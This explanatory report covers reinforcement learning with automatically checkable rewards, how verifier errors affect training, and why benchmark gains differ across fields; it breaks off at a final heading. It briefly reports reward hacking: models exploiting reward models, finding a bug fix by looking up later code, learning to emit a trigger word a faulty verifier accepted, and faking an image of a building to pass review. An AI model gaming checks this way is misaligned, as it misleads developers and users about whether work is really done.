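# The Uneven Supply of Automatically Checkable Training Tasks Across Fields

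## How reinforcement learning uses automatic checking

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model tries a task many times, a computer program scores each try, and the training software adjusts the model so that tries like the successful ones become more likely. AI companies widely adopted the method in 2025. In a review of that year, which Willison (2025) quotes, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it as the new major stage in building a language model.

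Reinforcement learning with automatic checking depends on tasks that a machine can score, and some fields have far more of these than others. A few lines of code can check a model's answer to a competition mathematics problem, which has one right answer, but they can't tell a good legal memo from a bad one.

### The training loop

Before reinforcement learning, a developer pretrains the model to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, mostly from web pages and books. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to produce a plausible attempt at almost anything, but it does little to favour correct attempts over fluent wrong ones.

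Reinforcement learning starts from those plausible attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, makes this point about its own base model: the pretraining text held a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already generate candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones and make them more common. The loop runs like this:

1. The training software draws a task, for example a mathematics problem, from a stock of them.
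2. The model produces a group of attempts at it. An attempt is one complete try, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. Attempts differ because the model picks each next word partly at random.
3. A verifier, meaning the program or model that scores attempts, gives each one a score, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The software changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the words in the better attempts become a little more probable and the words in the worse ones a little less. Then it draws another task.

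DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt's score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a set format, and nobody supplied worked solutions for the model to copy. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

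In step 4, the usual version of the algorithm gives every word in an attempt the same credit. If an attempt reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, the training reinforces that step along with the rest. The training therefore treats the verifier's verdict on the end product as a verdict on the whole attempt, and it can be no better than that verdict.

### Scoring an attempt against its group

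A score of 1 or 0 is not very informative without a baseline. A pass on a problem that the model nearly always fails is much more informative than a pass on one it always solves. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. This takes less computation than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains another model of similar size to estimate the baseline.

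Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 pass, so the average score is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These eight values add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the failures to the passes.

Standard GRPO does one more thing. It divides these values by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores disagree, which for 2 passes in 8 is 0.43. The passes then get about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Some later variants leave the division out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what it does. With pass-or-fail scores, the GRPO update for one task equals the average direction of the passing attempts minus the average direction of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation

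σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where G is the number of attempts and k the number that pass. The multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts pass. Without the division the multiplier becomes σ², which shrinks faster as the group gets closer to agreement, so very easy and very hard tasks count for less.

If all 8 attempts fail, the average is 0 and every attempt gets 0 − 0 = 0. If all 8 pass, the average is 1 and every attempt gets 1 − 1 = 0. Either way the weights receive no push from that task, and the computing time that went into the attempts is lost. For a task with pass rate p (the share of the model's attempts that the verifier accepts), the chance of such a silent group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Putting some numbers into the formula:

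| Pass rate | Silent with 8 attempts | Silent with 16 | Silent with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |

Real collections of tasks contain plenty at both extremes. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with a record of how often a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved each one in 64 tries. With 8 attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would be silent, and with 64 attempts 17% still would be. The model had never solved 4.0% of the problems and had always solved 7.2%, and for those no group size helps. (This is a calculation from a fixed record of difficulty; the authors' own training run used a simplified stand-in for a language model.)

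Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged a training run in which a 9-billion-parameter model made only 4 attempts at each school arithmetic problem. Of the 800 groups of attempts, 69% provided no learning signal, most of them because every attempt had failed.

Nie and colleagues also show that a unanimous group gives no training signal only when attempts are scored relative to the group, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of reinforcement learning. If the software instead scores every pass as +1 and every failure as −1, a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. With 4 attempts per problem, the model trained this way reached 73.8% accuracy on the test problems, against 28.4% with group-relative scoring. With 8 attempts, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%. The experiment is small, with one model and 200 training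 steps for the main comparison. The model also started at 25.5%, which is strangely low for a recent model on problems this easy, so some of the gain may come from learning to present its answers properly.

### Which tasks are worth training on

People who build training tasks have turned this into rules of thumb. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks. Several of them wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. (These aren't quite the same rule. One success in 64 is 1.6% and one in 128 is 0.8%, so the second version lets in harder tasks.)

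One reason for a minimum pass rate is that, as the table shows, nearly three in four groups of 16 attempts have no passes when the pass rate is 2%. The other is that zero passes may mean the task is broken. The question may omit something the solver needs, or the verifier may reject correct answers, an error known as a false reject. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable only if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer.

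At the easy end, one interviewee said that a task might be dropped in favour of harder ones once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A lack of training signal doesn't explain this, since 8 attempts at that pass rate include both passes and failures about 94% of the time. The more likely reason is that the model has little left to gain. It can improve by at most 30 percentage points, and the same computing time might do more on a task it passes 10% of the time.

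A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so it changes during training. The same interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting some of the impossible ones to come within reach as training goes on. Meanwhile, the easy tasks stop providing a useful training signal once the model passes them every time. A field therefore needs a continuing supply of checkable tasks near the edge of what the current model can do, because tasks that served last year's model well may be nearly useless for this year's.

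### Preferences and checks

Reinforcement learning on language models began without automatic checks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. People were shown several outputs for the same request and indicated which they preferred. OpenAI used these preferences to train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer, and that prediction served as the score in reinforcement learning.

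A preference reward works for any kind of writing, since people can nearly always say which of two answers they prefer. But the score is a reward model's estimate of human opinion, and training favors the highest-scoring answers, including ones the model overrates. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR and described it as the same procedure with a verification function in place of the reward model. The reward is a fixed positive number (they used 10) if the function finds the response correct, and 0 otherwise. They trained on about 30,000 prompts from two sets of mathematics problems with known answers and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can test. Using the checks alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to them.

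DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. It had no reliable check for general requests, so it used preference rewards there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure can lead to reward hacking. Between the last intermediate version and the finished model, scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard), while mathematics and coding scores mostly moved much less. This suggests that the preference rewards worked, but part of the gain is probably a closer fit to the tests' style of judging. Both tests ask a language model which answer it prefers, and DeepSeek-AI had built the preference data for its helpfulness reward by prompting another of its own models in ArenaHard's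 format.

Models can also exploit flaws in automatic checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a training task, and one described a model that could find the fix for a software bug by looking up later versions of the same code. A person can often find and fix such a flaw, but a reward model's errors are harder to find and fix because they are spread across millions of learned parameters.

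### Kinds of check, from strictest to loosest

Several kinds of verdict fall between a pure check and a pure preference. The order below runs from those that follow mechanically from fixed rules to those that rest on taste.

- A proof checker, such as the one built into the programming language Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed logical rules.
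- An executed test runs the code that the model wrote and compares its behaviour with the behaviour that the task calls for.
- An answer match compares the model's final answer, usually a number or a short expression, with a stored correct one and ignores the reasoning.
- A model judge with a reference answer is a language model that decides whether a freely worded response agrees with a stored correct answer.
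- A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for an open-ended response, which a model judge typically applies one at a time.
- A preference score estimates which response people would like better, without a correct answer or a stated list of criteria.

Even a strict test shows only whether code works correctly on the cases someone thought to include. One researcher also pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests while some are much better engineered than others.

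### The fields that already had checks

Mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering had automatic checks before anyone used them to train language models with reinforcement learning. Competition organisers wrote maths problems with single numerical answers because these are easy to mark. Programming contests judged entries by running them on prepared inputs, and software teams built test suites to catch their own mistakes. Law, writing, research judgement and business strategy have no comparable stock of checks. In those fields, another practitioner reads and judges the work, or people wait for the outcome.

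Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that this difference drives the uneven progress of language models. He says a model can practise a kind of work when it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. Models therefore improve quickly at mathematics and code, while their progress in creative and strategic work has to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from other kinds of work. DeepSeek-AI similarly reported from its own training that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

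Having an automatic check is not always enough. DeepSeek-AI had tests for software engineering but did little large-scale reinforcement learning there because the tests took too long to run, and it reported no great improvement over its earlier model on that kind of work. Where no ready-made check exists, companies can sometimes build one. Barber and Denain describe companies building imitation spreadsheets, office applications and customer databases, with graders attached, so that models can practise clerical work that was not previously thought to have checkable answers. A program can at least inspect the final state of a spreadsheet, but a negotiating strategy or a choice of research question may have no such end state, or may reach one only years later, after many other causes have affected the result.

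## Which fields have gained most so far

### Two findings from September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, then the company's general model, on difficult open-ended requests from many fields. Human trainers voted for the answer they preferred without knowing which model had written it. They chose o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report, names "personal writing" as a category where they preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the vote itself, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

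The gains in exam scores in the same release are also uneven, even though a machine can mark all of these exams. With a single try at each problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems and the finished o1 solved 74.4%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o's rating put it at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1's at the 89th. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5% to 92.8% and the chemistry score from 40.2% to 64.7%, but the biology score only from 61.6% to 69.2%. All three subjects have stored answers, so ease of checking can't explain why physics improved more than biology. The amount of calculation in each subject is a likelier explanation.

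*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same month, supports the same conclusion. It gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 conference papers between direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

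They then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations rather than planning them, and a conventional solver program carried them out even better.

Sprague and colleagues changed only the prompt, without training a model, and found that longer reasoning helped most in calculation. Their result makes it harder to explain the whole pattern by automatic checks alone. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at greater length, so mathematics may have gained most both because longer reasoning helps more there and because checks are plentiful. A list of gains by field can't separate the two effects.

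### Mathematics and software

Scores have risen most steeply in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, when Epoch AI opened it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new model of that name.

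The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the set, which now has 43 problems. Some of the rise could come from the corrections, since a faulty stored answer can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. But Epoch AI (2026) reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the corrections affected 42% of problems across the whole collection. Even if Tier 4 had a similar share of faults, and every one had caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, the 2025 score would still have been under 50%.

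In programming contests, automatic checks also help after training, because a system can write many candidate programs and test them before choosing which to submit. Draft legal memos cannot be filtered this way. OpenAI gave o1 further training in programming and had it attempt the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits as the human contestants, 50 submissions per problem and ten hours. The system chose its submissions partly by running candidates on the public tests and on tests that a model had written. It scored 213 points, which is the 49th percentile, while choosing at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal mark.

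OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, two years later, list no contest scores. Their coding benchmarks measure longer tasks, and the gains over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, vary widely. The score rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers complex command-line work, and from 42.7% to 63.9% on OpenAI's own set of database migrations. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, it rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%.

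Comparing two released models mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with everything else that changed between them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it tracks the company's models through a single training run. The larger model's DeepSWE score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million. Xiaomi also reports gains on work it calls less verifiable, such as web development. Besides pass-or-fail tests, the run used graders that compare the attempts in a group and reward the better ones, which accounted for about 13% of its computing cost.

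Gains have been uneven even within software. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that models generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults in it.

### The same two models under different checks

OpenAI's announcement can also be used to compare the same two models across different kinds of work. Raw gains are misleading here because a model that already scores 95% can't gain 20 points. The last column therefore gives the gain as a share of the points GPT-5.6 Sol was missing.

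| Benchmark | Work | Check | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Very hard mathematics | Program | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific analyses at a command line | Tests | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical computer work | Tests | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows in simulated software | Objectives completed | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
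| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Answer key | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical responses | Rubric and model judge | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |

The one row that depends on judging open-ended answers gained least. AutomationBench is the most informative of the other rows, since it covers ordinary clerical work and still rose by 23 points. This fits the idea that the kind of check matters more than whether the work is technical or professional, although OpenAI also says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments.

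Gains match checkability only loosely, though. DeepSWE would be near the bottom of this table at 5%, even though Xiaomi counts coding as verifiable work. LifeSciBench, a biology benchmark, went from 59.9% to 60.3%. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to publish, and six rows from one pair of models are weak evidence.

### Work that experts grade

Scores on professional work have risen fast too. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI models' win rate rose from roughly 10% to 35% in the year before GDPval's launch, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors.

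Later GDPval figures are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November model gained 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on an internal successor, GDPval v2, but gives no score for either model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, as in chess, based on blind comparisons between outputs. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 and GPT-5.5 followed with 1769, which on the usual Elo scale means the leader wins about two comparisons in three. These ratings are relative, so they don't show how close any model is to a professional.

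The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best system's share of projects completed at professional quality rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Law has the most closely watched benchmark. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task asks for a finished piece of legal work, such as a report on the contracts in an acquisition. Harvey uses an "all-pass standard", under which a task counts only if the work meets every criterion in the task's rubric (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*).

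Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies that rule to 120 unpublished tasks, with three model judges and no credit for work that contains a material fabrication. In its table of early December 2026, September's GPT-6 Astra passes 8.6% of tasks and November's GPT-6.2 Astra passes 15.0%. A version for lawyers, Astra for Law 6.2, leads with 20.8%. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate run with other judges, gives GPT-6 Astra 7.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra 16.3%, so the rise appears with both sets of judges.

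These pass rates are far below the share of individual criteria that the same models meet, which was 90.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis's run. The all-pass rule explains most of the gap. Suppose a task has 30 criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 90% it meets all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and at 95% about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Real failures probably cluster, so this calculation is only rough, but it shows why a small improvement in the work can produce a large jump in the pass rate. In law, over the same two months, the share of criteria met rose by three percentage points, while the all-pass rate rose by almost three-quarters.

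Scores also depend on what the judges look for. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passes 23.3% of tasks in Vals AI's run but 13.1% in Artificial Analysis's, which found 0.62 material fabrications per task. The two runs also use different judges, but the penalty for fabrications probably accounts for much of the gap.

Legora, another legal software company, found a much smaller improvement. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the previous model by about 3% on average across Legora's legal tasks, but by nearly 40% on one workflow with financial statements. Artificial Lawyer remarks that this workflow tested work with numbers more than with complex legal text. The gains within law may therefore follow the same pattern that Sprague and colleagues found across fields.

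Models score far lower on other tests of professional work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published GDPx in November 2026, with tasks of up to eight hours in 11 fields. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and those firms benefit if models appear to have much left to learn. The tasks are also harder than GDPval's. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, GDPval gives the model every detail it needs in the prompt, whereas in a GDPx finance task the model must find the facts among about 2,000 files. Information in AA-Briefcase is also spread across thousands of files, and the best model fully solved 3%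 of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

The scores of 35% on GDPval in 2025 and 12% on GDPx in 2026 come from different tests, so the drop is not evidence that models got worse at office work. Wherever the test stayed roughly the same, scores rose, often several-fold within a year. Gains in professional work have so far come later than gains in mathematics. It is hard to tell whether they have also been slower, because there is no common scale for comparing a solved problem with an acceptable contract review.

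Writing has almost no comparable numbers. None of the roughly 40 rows in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra measures the quality of prose. IBTimes UK quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra's writing as "more direct and specific", but that description isn't a measurement. Research has a benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, and the gain on it was large. But its 70 tasks are analyses that specialists defined in advance and supplied with tests, so it doesn't cover the choice of what to investigate.

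### How the need for a check distorts the record

Benchmarks, like training, need a way to score many answers cheaply and consistently. Fields with good checks therefore have many precise benchmarks, while other fields have few or none. Models could have become much better at writing essays since 2024, or slightly worse, without changing the published benchmark results.

A check that can score a benchmark can usually supply a training reward too, so the skills with the best measurements are often the ones that companies have been able to train most directly. Large gains on benchmarks with automatic checks are good evidence that training on checkable tasks works, but weak evidence that skills without benchmarks did not improve.

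When people do the grading, their disagreements make the scores less precise. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports that two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time on its law and finance questions, which come with rubrics. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis puts the figure at 71% for GDPval's experts. Disagreement on this scale can hide progress near the top of the scoring range. *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026), from Pearl, which sells expert judgement to companies that use AI, reports 72.5% agreement with licensed professionals for GPT-5 and 72.7% for the later GPT-5.5, and presents the plateau as a shortfall in the models. If professionals would agree with each other only about that often on Pearl's questions, a model as good as a typical professional would score about the same, and further improvement might not change the score.

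Replacing human judges with models can instead inflate scores. When the Remote Labor Index team tried it, the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. According to The Decoder, the team's explanation is that a fair judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is what current agents do worst. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model remained flawed, and only someone who opened the model would notice. The AI judge did rank the systems correctly, so model judges may be more useful for ranking systems than for measuring how much of a job a system can do.

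Benchmark scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions) kept rising well past the usual budget, while other benchmarks gained less. A table that reports scores at one budget per benchmark therefore understates ability more in some fields than in others, and these results suggest that mathematics and command-line work are among the most affected.

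## Judging whether a kind of work can be checked automatically

A developer who wants to train a model on a new kind of work should find out whether a machine can score that work before paying anyone to write tasks. The developer should assess one kind of task with a definite product, because a whole field is too broad to judge at once. Law, for example, includes finding the termination date in a contract, which a program can compare with a stored answer, and advising a client whether to sue, which has no stored answer.

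### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

In July 2025 AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a rule that he calls verifier's law: AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy the solutions are to check. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

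- Agreed truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, not just to sort them into right and wrong.

Speed and scale matter because training requires so many checks. Checking the 5.3 million attempts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take about 20 months.

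Wei accepts that most benchmarks lack a graded reward, but points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces one. That average can show which of two models is better, but not whether a failed attempt at a particular problem was nearly right or hopeless, which the training software would need.

Karpathy's criteria, from November 2025, largely overlap with Wei's. They require work to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. "Rewardable" combines agreed truth and low noise. "Efficient" covers how easily attempts can be made as well as how easily they can be checked. "Resettable" has no counterpart in Wei's list, and it excludes work whose effects can't be undone. Launching a product fails this test because the first launch changes the market, whereas a model can try to fix the same software bug a thousand times from identical copies of the code.

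Karpathy compares this with the arrival of computers. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could write out its full procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now it is enough that a machine can check whether the result is good.

### Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of doing

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Engineers needed years to write the code behind Instagram, but Wei notes that anyone can quickly see whether the site works (though not whether it is secure).

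Some work takes about as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing most of the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Other work takes longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take more time than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it improves health takes years.

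*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a related split when language models checked solutions written by language models. Checking had a larger advantage over solving on Sudoku and on 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle, than on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Mathematicians have a shortcut for checking matrix products, although the paper assumes there is none. A checker can multiply the claimed product by a random list of 0s and 1s, multiply the original matrices by the same list one after the other, and compare the results. One round takes far less work than the full multiplication and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so ten rounds miss at most one in a thousand. A task can therefore become easier to check when someone finds a better method.

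More often, a task becomes easier to check because someone prepares for it. With an answer key, a contest problem that would take an hour to re-solve can be checked by comparing two numbers. A good test suite similarly makes it easy to check code that would be tedious to read. In both cases an expert does the hard thinking once, and every later check takes little effort. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For Wei's example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would still have to look up the rest.

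Language models can do some of this preparation. *Veritas* (2026) reports that most tasks collected from real use come without a verifier, and describes a system that writes verifiers automatically. When the generated verifiers made mistakes on Terminal-Bench, they mainly rejected correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. The rival system whose verifiers judged best still ranked near the bottom, because a third of the solutions never got a verdict.

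Tasks can take a long time to check for very different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader commenting on it expects AI to take over work that is merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify work. Checking the diet is expensive, but a long enough trial would answer the question, whereas more money wouldn't produce an agreed verdict on the style of an essay.

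### Six kinds of work compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume the cheapest kind of check now in use for each kind of work.

| Work | Agreed truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Strong: one right answer | Strong: under a second | Strong: a small program, run in parallel | Strong: few false accepts, some false rejects over format | Weak: right or wrong |
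| Repository bug fix | Mostly strong: the bug is gone, but engineers differ on good code | Medium: the project must build and its tests must run | Medium: each attempt needs its own copy of the software | Medium: tests miss some wrong fixes | Medium: share of tests passed, though half a fix may be useless |
| Contract review | Medium: lawyers agree on what a clause says more than on how much it matters | Medium: a model judge must read the review against many criteria | Medium: each contract needs its own rubric | Medium to weak: judges miss errors and invented facts | Strong: share of criteria met |
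| Essay | Weak: good readers disagree | Medium: a quick overall verdict, slow fact-checking | Medium: judging is cheap, fact-checking isn't | Weak: style can sway the judge | Medium: readers can rank essays, but their rankings differ |
| Choice of research direction | Weak at first, clearer years later | Weak: months or years | Weak: each choice needs its own research project | Weak: skill and luck in carrying it out affect the result | Weak: no common scale for results |
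| Business strategy | Medium: profit counts, but people disagree about the period and the risk | Weak: years | Weak: a company can follow only one strategy at a time | Weak: rivals and the economy affect profit too | Strong in form: profit is a number |

Business strategy is among the hardest of the six to train on, despite its precise numerical score, because the score comes years later and nobody can tell how much of it the strategy caused. Contest mathematics is the easiest, even though it has almost no graded reward. A strong rating in one column therefore can't make up for a weak one elsewhere, and some columns matter more than others.

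The noise ratings for the first two rows are supported by measurements. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of right answers on average. For bug fixes, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit in which 25–28.5% of repository tasks accepted a wrong fix. That figure is the share of tasks with a flaw that a determined attacker could find. The share of ordinary wrong fixes that are accepted could be much lower.

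Automatic checking of contract review is limited by disagreement among experts, who agreed with each other about 80% of the time on Scale Labs' law and finance questions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people legitimately disagree about the right output, no verifier that gives a fixed yes or no can be fully accurate. Better preparation could still make contract review easier to check. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft a legal analysis and a formal verifier accept or reject each step, as in machine-checked mathematics. That might work for rules with precise conditions, such as filing deadlines, but it would help less with contract terms like "reasonable efforts", whose meaning lawyers argue over.

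### How a verifier's errors add up

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-accept rate as the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate as the share of right attempts that it rejects. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong also depends on what share of all attempts were wrong, so a false-accept rate of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of accepted attempts are wrong.

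Suppose a verifier has 5% false accepts and 3% false rejects, and the model makes 2,000 attempts. If half of them are right, the verifier accepts 970 of the 1,000 right attempts and 50 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Of the 1,020 attempts that earn a reward, 95% are right. If only one attempt in twenty is right, the verifier accepts 97 of the 100 right attempts and 95 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Now only 51% of the rewarded attempts are right, with the same verifier. In general, with a share r of attempts right, a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate b, the share of rewarded attempts that are right is

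r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a].

| Attempts that are right | Attempts the verifier accepts | Accepted attempts that are right | Learning speed compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 95% | 92% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 79% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 68% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 39% |

This verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, so a task that the model can't do at all would still show a 5% pass rate. Several task builders ask for a minimum pass rate of only 2–3%, so their rule of thumb would let an impossible task through. When correct attempts are rare, false accepts matter far more than false rejects. Cutting false accepts from 5% to 1% would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 51% to 84%, while removing every false reject would leave it at 51%.

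Training can still improve a model when half the rewards go to wrong attempts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO training with a verifier that errs at random. They found that the direction of learning depends on J, the share of right attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Here J is 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. While J is above zero, a right attempt is more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, so the model still improves, but more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

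The last column of the table comes from applying their equation to this verifier. The speed in that equation also depends on how much the rewards vary. Their experiments, which trained a small model to write Python programs, showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0. Learning more slowly can still produce a worse model when the computing budget is fixed. At J = 0.3, their model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

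The calculation assumes that errors are random, which is the less harmful case. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier gave wrong verdicts on 40% of the questions, but the model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with a correct verifier. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained a particular trigger, "python". The model learned to produce the trigger, and its real accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. Unlike random errors, errors that follow a pattern are ones a model can learn to cause. Whether errors follow a pattern is therefore more important than the error rate, and an assessment that reports only the rate leaves it out.

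### A procedure for one kind of task

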